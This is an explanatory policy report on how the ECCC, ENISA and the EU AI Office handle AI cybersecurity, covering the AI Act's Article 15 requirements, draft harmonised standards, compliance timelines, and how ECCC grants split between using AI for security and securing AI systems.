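# The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, ENISA, the AI Office and the AI Act's cybersecurity rules

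## What the ECCC, ENISA and the AI Office each do

Three EU bodies have the most to do with the security of AI systems. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), based in Bucharest, manages EU funding for cybersecurity research and for putting security technology into use. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), based in Athens, advises governments and EU institutions, helps them cooperate during incidents, and prepares certification schemes for digital products. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

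A company developing AI in Europe can apply to the ECCC for a grant, and has no obligations to the ECCC if it does not apply. ENISA's guidance is voluntary unless another law makes it binding. If the company provides a general-purpose AI model, the AI Office can demand its documents, test the model and fine the company.

### The ECCC and its money

The ECCC's legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2021/887, in force since 28 June 2021, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)630*. Under Article 3, its mission is to help the EU keep and develop its own cybersecurity research and industry, to support the resilience of networks and of commonly used hardware and software, and to make European security firms more competitive. Article 5 divides its tasks into strategic ones, such as setting priorities for research and deployment, and implementation tasks, chiefly writing and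 carrying out annual work programmes. Neither the mission nor the tasks mention artificial intelligence. The people who write the ECCC's programmes added AI to its work and could remove it.

The ECCC's money comes mainly from two EU programmes, Digital Europe, which pays for deploying digital technology, and Horizon Europe, which funds research. The regulation lets the ECCC draw up to €1.65 billion from Digital Europe, including up to €32 million for administration. According to the ECCC's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the centre writes the cybersecurity work programme for Digital Europe but has no direct part in drafting the one for Horizon Europe. The Commission adopts the Horizon Europe work programme, and the ECCC launches the calls, evaluates the proposals and manages the projects.

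Each member state also has a national coordination centre, a public body that links the ECCC to local firms, researchers and authorities. These centres help applicants prepare proposals, assess which organisations may join the ECCC's registered community of experts, and can pass on grants to local firms. They may also receive EU grants directly under certain conditions, according to EUR-Lex's *European cybersecurity network and competence centre*, the official summary of the regulation. The main condition is that the Commission has decided the centre has the capacity to manage the funds.

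A small AI company's closest point of contact is probably its national centre, but few companies seem to know what these centres offer. A working group of the ECCC's board ran a survey of community needs that closed in March 2026 with 350 responses. In the preliminary results, 85% of respondents were not fully aware of what the national centres do. People who answer such a survey are likely to know more than the average firm, so awareness among other firms may be even lower.

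### How the board decides

A Governing Board adopts the ECCC's strategy, work programmes and budget. It has one representative from each of the 27 member states and two from the Commission. The Commission's two representatives vote as one. Article 15 of the regulation requires the board to look for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs at least 75% of the votes of all members, and the weight of each vote depends on the subject.

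The Commission holds 26% of the votes on the annual and multiannual work programmes and the budget, and the member states hold the other 74%. These decisions need 75%, so the Commission can block one even when all 27 governments support it. If the states share their 74% equally, each has about 2.74%, and the Commission needs 18 of them to reach 75%. Ten states acting together can therefore block a programme that the Commission wants.

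Most other decisions follow a simpler rule. The Commission and each member state have one vote each, and a decision needs 21 of the 28 votes. The Commission has no veto. This rule covers the ECCC's long-term strategy, which the regulation calls the Agenda, and its working arrangements with other EU bodies. Losing a vote on the Agenda would matter little to the Commission, because under Article 2 the Agenda does not bind the board when it decides on annual work programmes.

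This arithmetic limits how far the AI Office can steer ECCC spending. The office has no seat of its own on the board, and the regulation gives it no right to propose or approve ECCC calls. As part of the Commission, it can try to shape the position of the Commission's two representatives, which gives it some influence over the Commission's veto. The Commission can use that veto to block a proposal, but to get a new AI priority into the Digital Europe work programme against opposition, it would need the support of at least 18 governments.

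Informal influence may matter more than votes. The ECCC's executive director drafts the work programmes after consulting the Commission, and the board can invite representatives of EU bodies to its meetings as observers. Horizon Europe offers an even more direct route to influence, because the Commission itself decides on the research topics.

### ENISA as adviser

ENISA, a permanent agency set up in 2004, has its present mandate from the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. *ENISA* (2025), a review of the agency by the think tank Interface, lists eight areas of work under the act: EU cybersecurity policy, capacity-building, operational cooperation, certification, threat analysis, public awareness, research advice and international cooperation. Later laws added other tasks. ENISA now maintains a European database of software vulnerabilities, and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security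 of hardware and software products, requires it to set up the platform on which manufacturers report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

The work of ENISA and the ECCC could most easily overlap in research advice. Articles 5 and 10 of the ECCC's regulation require the ECCC to cooperate with ENISA and avoid duplicating ENISA's activities. Article 12 makes ENISA a permanent, non-voting observer on the ECCC's board. Under Article 13(4), the board and the executive director must take into account any relevant strategic advice from ENISA when they decide on the Agenda and the work programmes, but they need not follow it.

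The ECCC and ENISA signed a memorandum of understanding in August 2023 and also have a service-level agreement. In 2025 they added a contribution agreement to support European cybersecurity competitions. They divide the work on the cyber hubs, which are national and cross-border centres that detect threats and share information about them. The ECCC runs the joint purchasing and the grants that equip the hubs. ENISA drafted the guidelines on how the hubs should exchange data, with input from a working group of the ECCC's board, and finished them in February 2026.

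It is less clear whether the ECCC has a similar arrangement with the AI Office. In its assessment of 2025, the ECCC's board welcomed agreements with "different Directorates and executive agencies" of the Commission, but did not name them there. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. That department also works with the ECCC on the cyber hubs and is ENISA's partner in the Commission, so officials have many opportunities to coordinate without a formal agreement.

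ENISA has an advisory role under the AI Act. In recital 78, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the legislators wrote that the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties by themselves. Article 67 is binding and makes ENISA a permanent member of the advisory forum, which brings together industry, academia and civil society to advise the Commission and the board of national AI representatives. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the three European standards organisations also have permanent seats. The ECCC has none, so it has no guaranteed way to tell the forum which security tools European firms are building, except perhaps through ENISA.

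### The AI Office as supervisor

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Article 88 gives it the exclusive power to do so and has it entrust the work to the AI Office. The office can proceed in steps:

- Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over technical documentation and other information.
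- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, if the documents do not suffice or if it needs to investigate large-scale risks. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

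Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (the law's term for the most capable models) must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including the risk that the model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The provider must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on, for example against theft.

The AI Office does not yet have the testing capacity to match its powers. CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI* reports that the Commission plans a dedicated call to build EU capacity for evaluating advanced models, and expects it to be operational in 2027. Until then, the office must rely on its own staff and any outside experts it can appoint to evaluate models.

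National market surveillance authorities, rather than the ECCC, ENISA or the AI Office, check most high-risk AI systems. The AI Act subjects these systems to strict requirements because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure. The AI Office supervises them mainly where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. A firm that sells AI software for managing a power grid will therefore usually answer to a national authority for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity duties in Article 15.

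### More money for ENISA, or fewer tasks

ENISA's growing list of tasks has led to an argument about what the agency is for. In March 2025, the think tank Interface found that ENISA needed more staff than its budget covered, that new laws kept adding to its work, and that newer EU cybersecurity bodies were contesting its role. Interface said policymakers could either give ENISA the money and staff its mandate requires or reduce the mandate to fit its resources, and argued that either option would be better than leaving things as they were.

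ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists spending commitments of €26.7 million for the year, or 99.96% of the agency's budget. That year ENISA also signed contribution agreements worth €28.1 million with the Commission's digital department. One of them covers the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident-response services that ENISA buys from private companies for member states and EU institutions. ENISA began as an adviser, but its role is no longer purely advisory, and it now handles sums from such agreements comparable to its own budget.

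In December 2024, national ministers meeting in the Council of the EU asked the Commission to give ENISA a focused mandate, with prioritised tasks and "a more precise division of tasks and competences" with respect to other actors. The Commission responded on 20 January 2026 by proposing the Cybersecurity Act 2, which would replace the 2019 act. The quotation comes from the Council of the European Union's progress report on that proposal, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

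The Commission chose to expand ENISA's role. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of the proposal, ENISA would build stores of threat intelligence, issue early alerts, provide vulnerability management services and set up EU-wide attestations of cybersecurity skills. New certification schemes would normally take no more than 12 months to develop. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), EuRepoC, a research group that tracks cyber incidents, interprets the plan as an attempt to make ENISA a hub for shared situational awareness. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE calls for a similar role in *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), with ENISA as a "trusted EU coordination hub".

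ENISA's budget would also grow. The Commission estimates that the agency will need €341 million for 2028 to 2034, or about €49 million a year, which is 81.5% more than in 2025. The increase looks smaller when contribution agreements are included, because ENISA's 2025 budget and the agreements it signed that year total almost €55 million. The comparison is rough, since an agreement can pay for several years of work, but it suggests that part of the new money may replace temporary funding with permanent funding. Whether ENISA has more money for each task will depend on how much of the agreement funding continues alongside the larger budget.

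The European Parliament's summary of the proposal mentions no change to the ECCC's role, and it mentions artificial intelligence only as one of the technologies changing both attack and defence. Going by this summary, the proposal would considerably strengthen ENISA's operational role but do little to settle who does what on AI security.

The Council of the European Union recorded that by May 2026 member states broadly supported the proposal's aims but wanted clarification on the early alerts, a planned ransomware helpdesk and ENISA's place in the network of national incident-response teams. Several questioned a plan for each state to send two national experts to the agency, 54 people in all. Several also asked the Council's lawyers to examine the proposal's legal basis, the EU's power to regulate the internal market. Interface had pointed out a year earlier that ENISA's operational work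 already reached beyond internal-market aims, although the governments' doubts may have had more to do with the proposal's rules on foreign suppliers.

At the start of December 2026, governments reportedly dropped a planned power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared Chinese economic retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). Regulators would look at individual companies instead. The Cybersecurity Act 2 was still under negotiation at that point, and ENISA's 2019 mandate remains in force until a new law replaces it.

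### The ECCC's end date

ENISA is negotiating over growth, while the ECCC's future after 2029 is still undecided. Under Article 47 of its regulation, the ECCC runs from 28 June 2021 to 31 December 2029, after which winding-up starts automatically. For the centre to continue, the Commission would first have to evaluate it, including its overlaps with other EU bodies, and then propose an extension.

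Its main source of funding, the Digital Europe Programme, ends sooner, in 2027. The Commission has proposed folding the programme into a new European Competitiveness Fund under the 2028–2034 budget. In October 2025 the ECCC's board asked a working group to assess what role the centre would have in that budget and fund, and to start work on a new long-term strategy in 2026. The dates already matter for applicants, because a three-year security project that starts in late 2027 would still be running when the ECCC's mandate expires, and another body would have to take over the grant.

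## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The article applies only to high-risk systems.

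### What the three requirements mean

The AI Act does not define accuracy or robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the law's wording with the terms that machine-learning researchers use. On their reading, accuracy is how well a system does its intended job, robustness is resilience against unintentional disturbances, and cybersecurity is resilience against deliberate attacks. An AI system that sets the chlorine dose in a town's water network could fail in any of these ways:

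- On an ordinary day, with every sensor working, the system calculates too low a dose. This is a failure of accuracy.
- A sensor freezes in an unusually cold winter and keeps sending the same reading, and the system goes on dosing as if nothing had changed. This is a failure of robustness.
- An attacker makes small changes to the sensor data so that the system chooses a dangerous dose. This is a failure of cybersecurity.

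Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figures, in the instructions for use. They can achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, they must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later decisions. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, lists the AI-specific attacks and weaknesses that providers must address where appropriate:

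- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components that the developer uses in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model
- model flaws.

Providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Nolte and colleagues point out that the list is not exhaustive and that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning.

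### Why "appropriate" needs standards

Article 15 contains no thresholds, so it does not specify how many dosing errors are acceptable or how strong an attack the system must withstand. Other articles add only that the provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that some risk may remain if it is acceptable.

The choice of metric alone can change the result. Researchers often measure a model's robustness by how far its accuracy falls from normal data to disturbed data. Suppose the water system must also raise an alarm when the water is contaminated, which happens on 10 days in 1,000. With working sensors it catches nine of the ten cases, and with faulty sensors only two. If it never raises a false alarm, its overall accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, which looks robust, but its detection rate falls from 90% to 20%. Article 15 leaves the choice between these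 metrics to the provider.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that researchers mostly test models, while the AI Act regulates whole systems, including their sensors, databases and user interfaces. They conclude that providers must assess each component individually, and they find no indication of how much a system's performance may vary over time and still count as consistent. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" for robustness, but only "resilient" for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the robustness duty may be stricter because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers.

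Harmonised standards are meant to settle what level of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity is appropriate. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must itself justify the levels it chose. That is harder for a small firm than for a large one with its own lawyers and test laboratories.

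### The draft standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The work is late. The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, and a new request in 2025 moved it to August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's November 2025 meeting.

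The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is the most relevant to Article 15(5). Working Group 5 of JTC 21 wrote it. A provider following the draft would first identify what needs protection and the conditions in which the system operates, then the vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It would then choose measures against each type of attack in Article 15, test them and document the results. The tests cover poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, and include red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. A separate part covers generative AI.

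The draft closes some gaps in the law. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that attackers exploit. It also covers organisational measures, which Article 15 mentions for robustness but not for cybersecurity. Providers would still have room for judgement. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they could use another measure, provided they justify the choice in their documentation.

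The draft standard prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. For example, it would not deal with a default password on a water company's control server, even though that would be a serious weakness.

National standards bodies opened the draft to public comment in mid-May 2026. The German body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July, and the Lithuanian enquiry closed on 14 July. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the draft as a European standard on 12 January 2027. The Commission would then have to cite it in the Official Journal before it could give a presumption of conformity.

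The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. In May 2025, JTC 21 began a project, listed by DIN, to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2. The committee has since split the subject in two, and that number now belongs to a draft on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as prEN 18229-4, and DIN lists robustness as prEN 18229-5. Both projects formally began on 4 August 2026 under Working Group 4. The drafters can presumably reuse earlier text, but they have less than 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain an acceptable error rate for water treatment.

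It is unclear how much ENISA contributes to these drafts. The foreword to prEN 18282 credits only the JTC 21 working group. ENISA has a clearer role in certification under the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019).

In September 2025, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards. A civil society organisation had complained about how little the standards bodies must disclose, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

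Firms that want guidance sooner can use ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a published standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The Commission addressed its original request for AI Act standards to the other two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, so following the ETSI standard probably brings no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

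### Two other routes for cybersecurity

A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk AI system and its manufacturer's processes meet that act's essential requirements, the system counts under Article 12 of the act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. In 2026, the legislators added the same rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3).

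According to recital 77 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, a manufacturer that takes this route should still include AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, in its risk assessment. The recital also leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place, so a chlorine-dosing system could satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act but break Article 15 by miscalculating the dose.

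The other option is EU cybersecurity certification. Under Article 42(2), which the European Commission's *Article 42* summarises, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. The Commission must first have published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal. Recital 122, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, again does not extend the presumption to accuracy or robustness.

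Nolte and colleagues note that the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes accidental threats, while the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act might therefore cover some protection against sensor failure without giving the provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's robustness requirements.

Certification could still save work under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires an outside assessment for some products. Article 27 of that act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), waives that assessment for requirements covered by an EU certificate at "substantial" level or higher.

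### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

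Under the text of Article 113 now adopted, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as critical infrastructure, employment and education. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they are part of products regulated under Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The Cyber Resilience Act becomes fully applicable on 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III date.

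A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives firms a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even though a redesign may be the best way to fix a weakness.

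### How the rules for models differ

Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The threats include theft, accidental leaks and attempts to get around a model's safety measures. Nolte and colleagues doubt that "adequate" differs much from "appropriate" in Article 15, since the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both.

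Researchers found no explicit robustness requirement in Article 55. Under that article, a model's provider has no duty to keep it reliable when data are noisy or conditions change, so a firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model and sells it must test for this itself.

Model providers can rely on codes of practice to show how they comply. Unlike harmonised standards, these codes give no presumption of conformity.

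### Example: a small firm and a water network

Suppose a small firm launches an AI system in early 2028 that controls the pumps and chlorine dosing of a water network. It would go through these steps:

1. The firm checks whether the system is high-risk. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water. Since the 2026 amendment, a tool used only to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that merely picks the cheapest hours for pumping may fall outside the rules, but chlorine dosing falls inside them.

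2. It sets up risk management and quality management. The matching drafts are prEN 18228, which went to public enquiry in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and prEN 18286. The enquiry on prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Small firms without partner or linked companies may use a simplified quality management system.

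3. It designs and tests the system for Article 15. It can use prEN 18229-4 for accuracy, prEN 18229-5 for robustness and prEN 18282 for AI-specific security, if these are finished and the Commission has cited them. The Cyber Resilience Act will probably apply to the product anyway, so the firm could use its declaration under that act for the cybersecurity part.

4. It prepares the technical documentation, for which small firms can use a simplified form, and carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body under the AI Act.

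5. It sells the system under the supervision of the national market surveillance authority, to which it must also report serious incidents.

The AI Act does not require an outside body to check the chlorine dosing system before it goes into use. The authority may first examine it only after a complaint or an accident, so good standards matter even more here than for products that an independent laboratory tests before sale.

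The AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the 2026 amendment extended this to models from the same corporate group. The office also supervises systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The same-company rule does not cover AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Even if the water firm had trained its own general-purpose model, the national authority would supervise the control system and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

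## What ECCC funding pays for and whether it helps providers comply

ECCC funding will probably do little to help providers of high-risk AI systems meet Article 15 by the time it applies. Article 15 is about the "security of AI", which means protecting AI systems themselves against attacks such as data poisoning. A much smaller part of the centre's AI money pays for this than for "AI for security", which receives most of the money and means using AI to protect other systems, for example by detecting attacks on a network.

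### How the money reaches a project

The money passes through several stages:

1. The EU's seven-year budget gives Digital Europe and Horizon Europe a sum to spend by the end of 2027.
2. A work programme for each of the two divides the money into topics.
3. The ECCC opens a call for proposals on some of the topics. The call document, such as the ECCC's *Deploying Strategic Cyber Capabilities Across Europe* (2025), sets out the scope, expected outcomes, funding rate and conditions for each topic.
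4. Firms, universities and public bodies apply, often in groups. The ECCC organises the evaluation, signs grant agreements with the winners, pays some of the money in advance and monitors the work.
5. Some of the winners are national coordination centres, which can pass on part of their grant to local firms.

The ECCC takes time to award grants. It opened one Digital Europe call in July 2024, closed it in March 2025 and signed the grants later that year. It received 172 proposals for the call and funded 32.

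### The Digital Europe budget

In March 2025 the board adopted the centre's first work programme of its own, worth about €390 million over three years. The ECCC (2025) planned to spend €142 million on new technologies, mainly AI and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It set aside €121 million for the Cyber Solidarity Act, the law that provides for the cyber hubs, and €118 million for other work, including hospital security and help with EU legislation. The remaining €9 million was for support costs such as evaluations.

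Two topics, worth €65 million or a sixth of the budget, are about AI:

- **AI-based security tools for authorities and critical sectors:** €45 million, in three calls of €15 million each. The users are mainly cyber hubs, national incident-response teams and operators of essential services.
- **AI-powered security for small firms:** €20 million, in one call. It pays for simple toolkits that assess risks, warn of threats and help a firm report an incident.

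Projects under both topics last about three years. The general funding rate for AI topics is 50%, and participants must cover the rest. Both topics are open to companies, researchers and public bodies, but Article 12(5) of the Digital Europe regulation limits them to organisations based in the EU and controlled by member states or their nationals. Organisations from associated countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway and Iceland, have equal status.

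The board has since amended the programme three times, most recently in July 2026, according to the ECCC. In October 2025 it moved €35 million to AI Gigafactories, large facilities for developing and training AI models (ECCC, 2025). *Upcoming funding opportunities for cybersecurity*, a presentation by an ECCC policy officer (Tirtea, 2026), lists the same amounts for the AI topics in 2026 and 2027 as the original programme, but lower amounts for cyber hubs, preparedness testing and the national centres.

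The first €15 million call for AI tools closed on 31 March 2026. On 1 September the ECCC (2026) opened a €96 million call, which closes on 14 January 2027. It includes the second €15 million and the €20 million for small firms, so the July amendment left those two amounts unchanged. In March 2026 the ECCC still planned to offer the last €15 million in 2027.

### The Horizon Europe topics and the total

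In 2025 the ECCC ran a €40 million Horizon Europe topic on generative AI for cybersecurity applications. The European Commission then adopted its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), under which the ECCC ran a topic called SecureAI in 2026. The ECCC's call notice, *Cybersecurity* (2026), allocates €21.2 million to SecureAI for making AI models and systems more resistant to attack. A further topic on AI for cybersecurity should open in March 2027. It will share €71.8 million with three other topics, and Tirtea gives no separate amount for it.

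The table sorts the five topics by their main purpose.

| Topic | Programme | Call years | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based tools for authorities and critical sectors | Digital Europe | 2025–2027 | €45 million | AI for security |
| AI-powered security for small firms | Digital Europe | 2026 | €20 million | AI for security |
| Generative AI for cybersecurity | Horizon Europe | 2025 | €40 million | AI for security |
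| SecureAI | Horizon Europe | 2026 | €21.2 million | Security of AI |
| AI for cybersecurity applications | Horizon Europe | 2027 | Part of €71.8 million | AI for security |

Without the 2027 research topic, the total is €126.2 million, of which €105 million (83%) goes to AI for security and €21.2 million (17%) to the security of AI. The split is approximate because projects under the Digital Europe topics may also work on protecting AI. Still, the €35 million that the board moved to AI Gigafactories is more than the ECCC offers under its only topic devoted to the security of AI.

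The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) gives a larger figure of €200 million for investment in both kinds of work by the end of the current EU budget in 2027. The money comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The plan does not break the total down between the two kinds, give a start date or list the projects.

The €200 million probably includes most of the ECCC topics above, so adding the two totals would count those topics twice. The difference of about €74 million could come from the 2027 research topic, older projects or spending outside the ECCC. Even if all of it went to the security of AI, AI for security would still receive slightly more than half of the €200 million.

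### What the projects have produced

At the end of 2025 the ECCC had 165 Digital Europe projects under way, and 40 Horizon Europe projects under way or in preparation. Few results on AI are available yet. The three largest examples all use AI mainly to defend other systems:

- **The Horizon Europe flagships.** The Commission expects three flagship projects to start at the end of 2026. They will develop and test AI that monitors systems, detects attacks and repairs damage, including after attacks that target AI. They will also work on generative AI tools for compliance and automated repair. They probably come from the €40 million generative AI topic, which would give them about €13 million each if they shared all of it equally.
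- **ENSOC.** This cross-border cyber hub links eight countries, including Spain, Italy and the Netherlands. The ECCC expects such hubs to use AI to detect threats. It began the joint purchase of ENSOC's equipment in May 2024 and was still launching parts of it in October 2025. One part attracted no successful candidate, so the ECCC opened direct negotiations in February 2026.
- **ATHENA.** This hub links Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Bulgaria and Belgium. Its purchasing began in June 2024, and the ECCC launched the first three parts of the main phase in December 2025.

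The ECCC's list, by type, of the tools that Digital Europe projects produced in 2025 adds up to 198, including 25 for monitoring system logs, 23 for threat intelligence and 20 for finding vulnerabilities. Only three are listed under AI and machine learning. But AI was by far the most common technology in the projects' tools, so most of it must be in tools listed under other types. The list does not show whether any of the three AI tools protects AI systems.

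### The ECCC's case and its limit

When the ECCC (2025) announced the work programme, it promised to support the integration of cybersecurity requirements from several EU laws, including the AI Act. One topic in the September 2026 call fits this promise better than the AI topics do. It offers €20 million to help organisations comply with EU law, including "specific requirements of the AI Act", and the ECCC plans another €12 million for 2027. The call announcement does not name these requirements, and the same money must also cover the Cyber Resilience Act, the data protection rules and several other laws.

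A grant, unlike a cited harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The ECCC requires the AI tools it funds to comply with the AI Act, but the applicant has to meet that condition. A provider with a grant must go through the same conformity assessment as one without.

The funding could still make compliance easier if the projects work on the security of AI and produce standards or usable tools. Providers would also need to have access to the results in time.

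### Do the projects work on the security of AI?

SecureAI covers data poisoning, adversarial attacks, hidden backdoors in models and the protection of confidential data, which is close to the list of attacks in Article 15. The €45 million Digital Europe topic is also open to tools that protect AI and to work on certifying AI products.

The main objection is that applicants to the Digital Europe topic can ignore those parts. A proposal needs only one activity from a long list, most of which concerns detecting threats, finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The tools must be secure, which should teach their developers something about protecting AI, but these developers are often not the companies that need help with Article 15. AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk, but recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A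 firm that sells a water company an AI system for detecting intruders on its network therefore usually has no Article 15 duties for that product, unlike a firm that sells it an AI system for chlorine dosing.

The funding also covers little of what Article 15 requires on accuracy and robustness. In its funding topic for small firms, the ECCC describes robustness as "the ability to resist cyberattacks". The AI Act treats that ability mainly as cybersecurity, so a project could meet the ECCC's description without addressing faults such as a frozen sensor.

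### Do the results reach standards or usable tools?

The ECCC wants the projects it funds to help providers comply. The expected results of the €45 million topic include contributions to standards and certification, and tools that the projects have tested in relevant conditions. SecureAI should produce methods for detecting and limiting attacks on AI. Providers could use such methods to carry out the tests in prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI security.

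However, public comment on the draft of that standard ended before the SecureAI call closed in September 2026, so the projects' findings could at best go into a later revision. None of the EU certification schemes that the ECCC listed in March 2025 was specific to AI. One, based on general criteria for digital products, had been adopted, and two, for cloud services and 5G, were in preparation.

Tools may be the more realistic route, but projects often struggle to get them into use. The European Commission describes Europe's AI-powered security products as fragmented, "insufficiently tested in operational environments" and far from large-scale use. That description covers products that use AI for security, where the EU has focused most of its effort, but there is no obvious reason why tools that secure AI systems would be adopted faster.

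The most useful results so far may be six tools for complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. Complying with that act can also count as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, so these tools could help a provider even if their developers didn't consider the AI Act.

### Do they arrive before the rules apply?

For the first providers, which must comply with Article 15 from December 2027, mostly not.

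The ECCC plans to sign the first AI tool grants by early 2027. Three-year projects that start then will end around the beginning of 2030. The current call closes in January 2027. If the ECCC needs nine months to evaluate proposals and sign grants, the projects it funds will start in autumn 2027, only weeks before the first deadline. They include the projects funded by the €20 million for help with EU law, which would be most useful to providers well before that date.

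SecureAI has a similar timing problem. The previous year's Horizon Europe call closed in November 2025, and the Commission expects its flagship projects to start at the end of 2026. At the same pace, the SecureAI projects would start in the second half of 2027, and research of this kind usually takes several years.

The best counterargument is that providers will have to comply with Article 15 for as long as it is in force, so a firm that launches its first product in 2029 could benefit from work that came too late for a firm launching in early 2028. Projects can also release results before they end.

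### Can providers get the money or use the results?

Many AI providers are eligible in principle, since private companies may apply under both Digital Europe AI topics. Small firms have done well in some calls. In the call that closed in March 2025, 125 of the 479 small firms in the proposals were in winning projects, and they received €64.6 million of the €102.1 million awarded. These figures are not specific to AI providers.

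Other calls were harder for small firms. In the next Digital Europe call, they received €14.4 million of €54.2 million, partly because one of its three topics was for the national centres. Horizon Europe research money is the hardest to get. Only 59 of the 688 small firms in proposals for the 2024 call were in winning projects, and in the 2025 call, which included generative AI, the ECCC chose 15 of 265 proposals. SecureAI is also part of Horizon Europe, so a small provider would be unwise to count on it.

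At Digital Europe's 50% funding rate, a project with €2 million in costs needs €1 million from other sources. A firm without much cash may be unable to take part even with a good proposal. The ownership rule excludes other firms completely. If an American company owns a European subsidiary that sells high-risk AI, the subsidiary must meet Article 15 but cannot receive a grant under these topics. Horizon Europe is more open, and its 2024 call funded participants from countries such as the United Kingdom and Israel.

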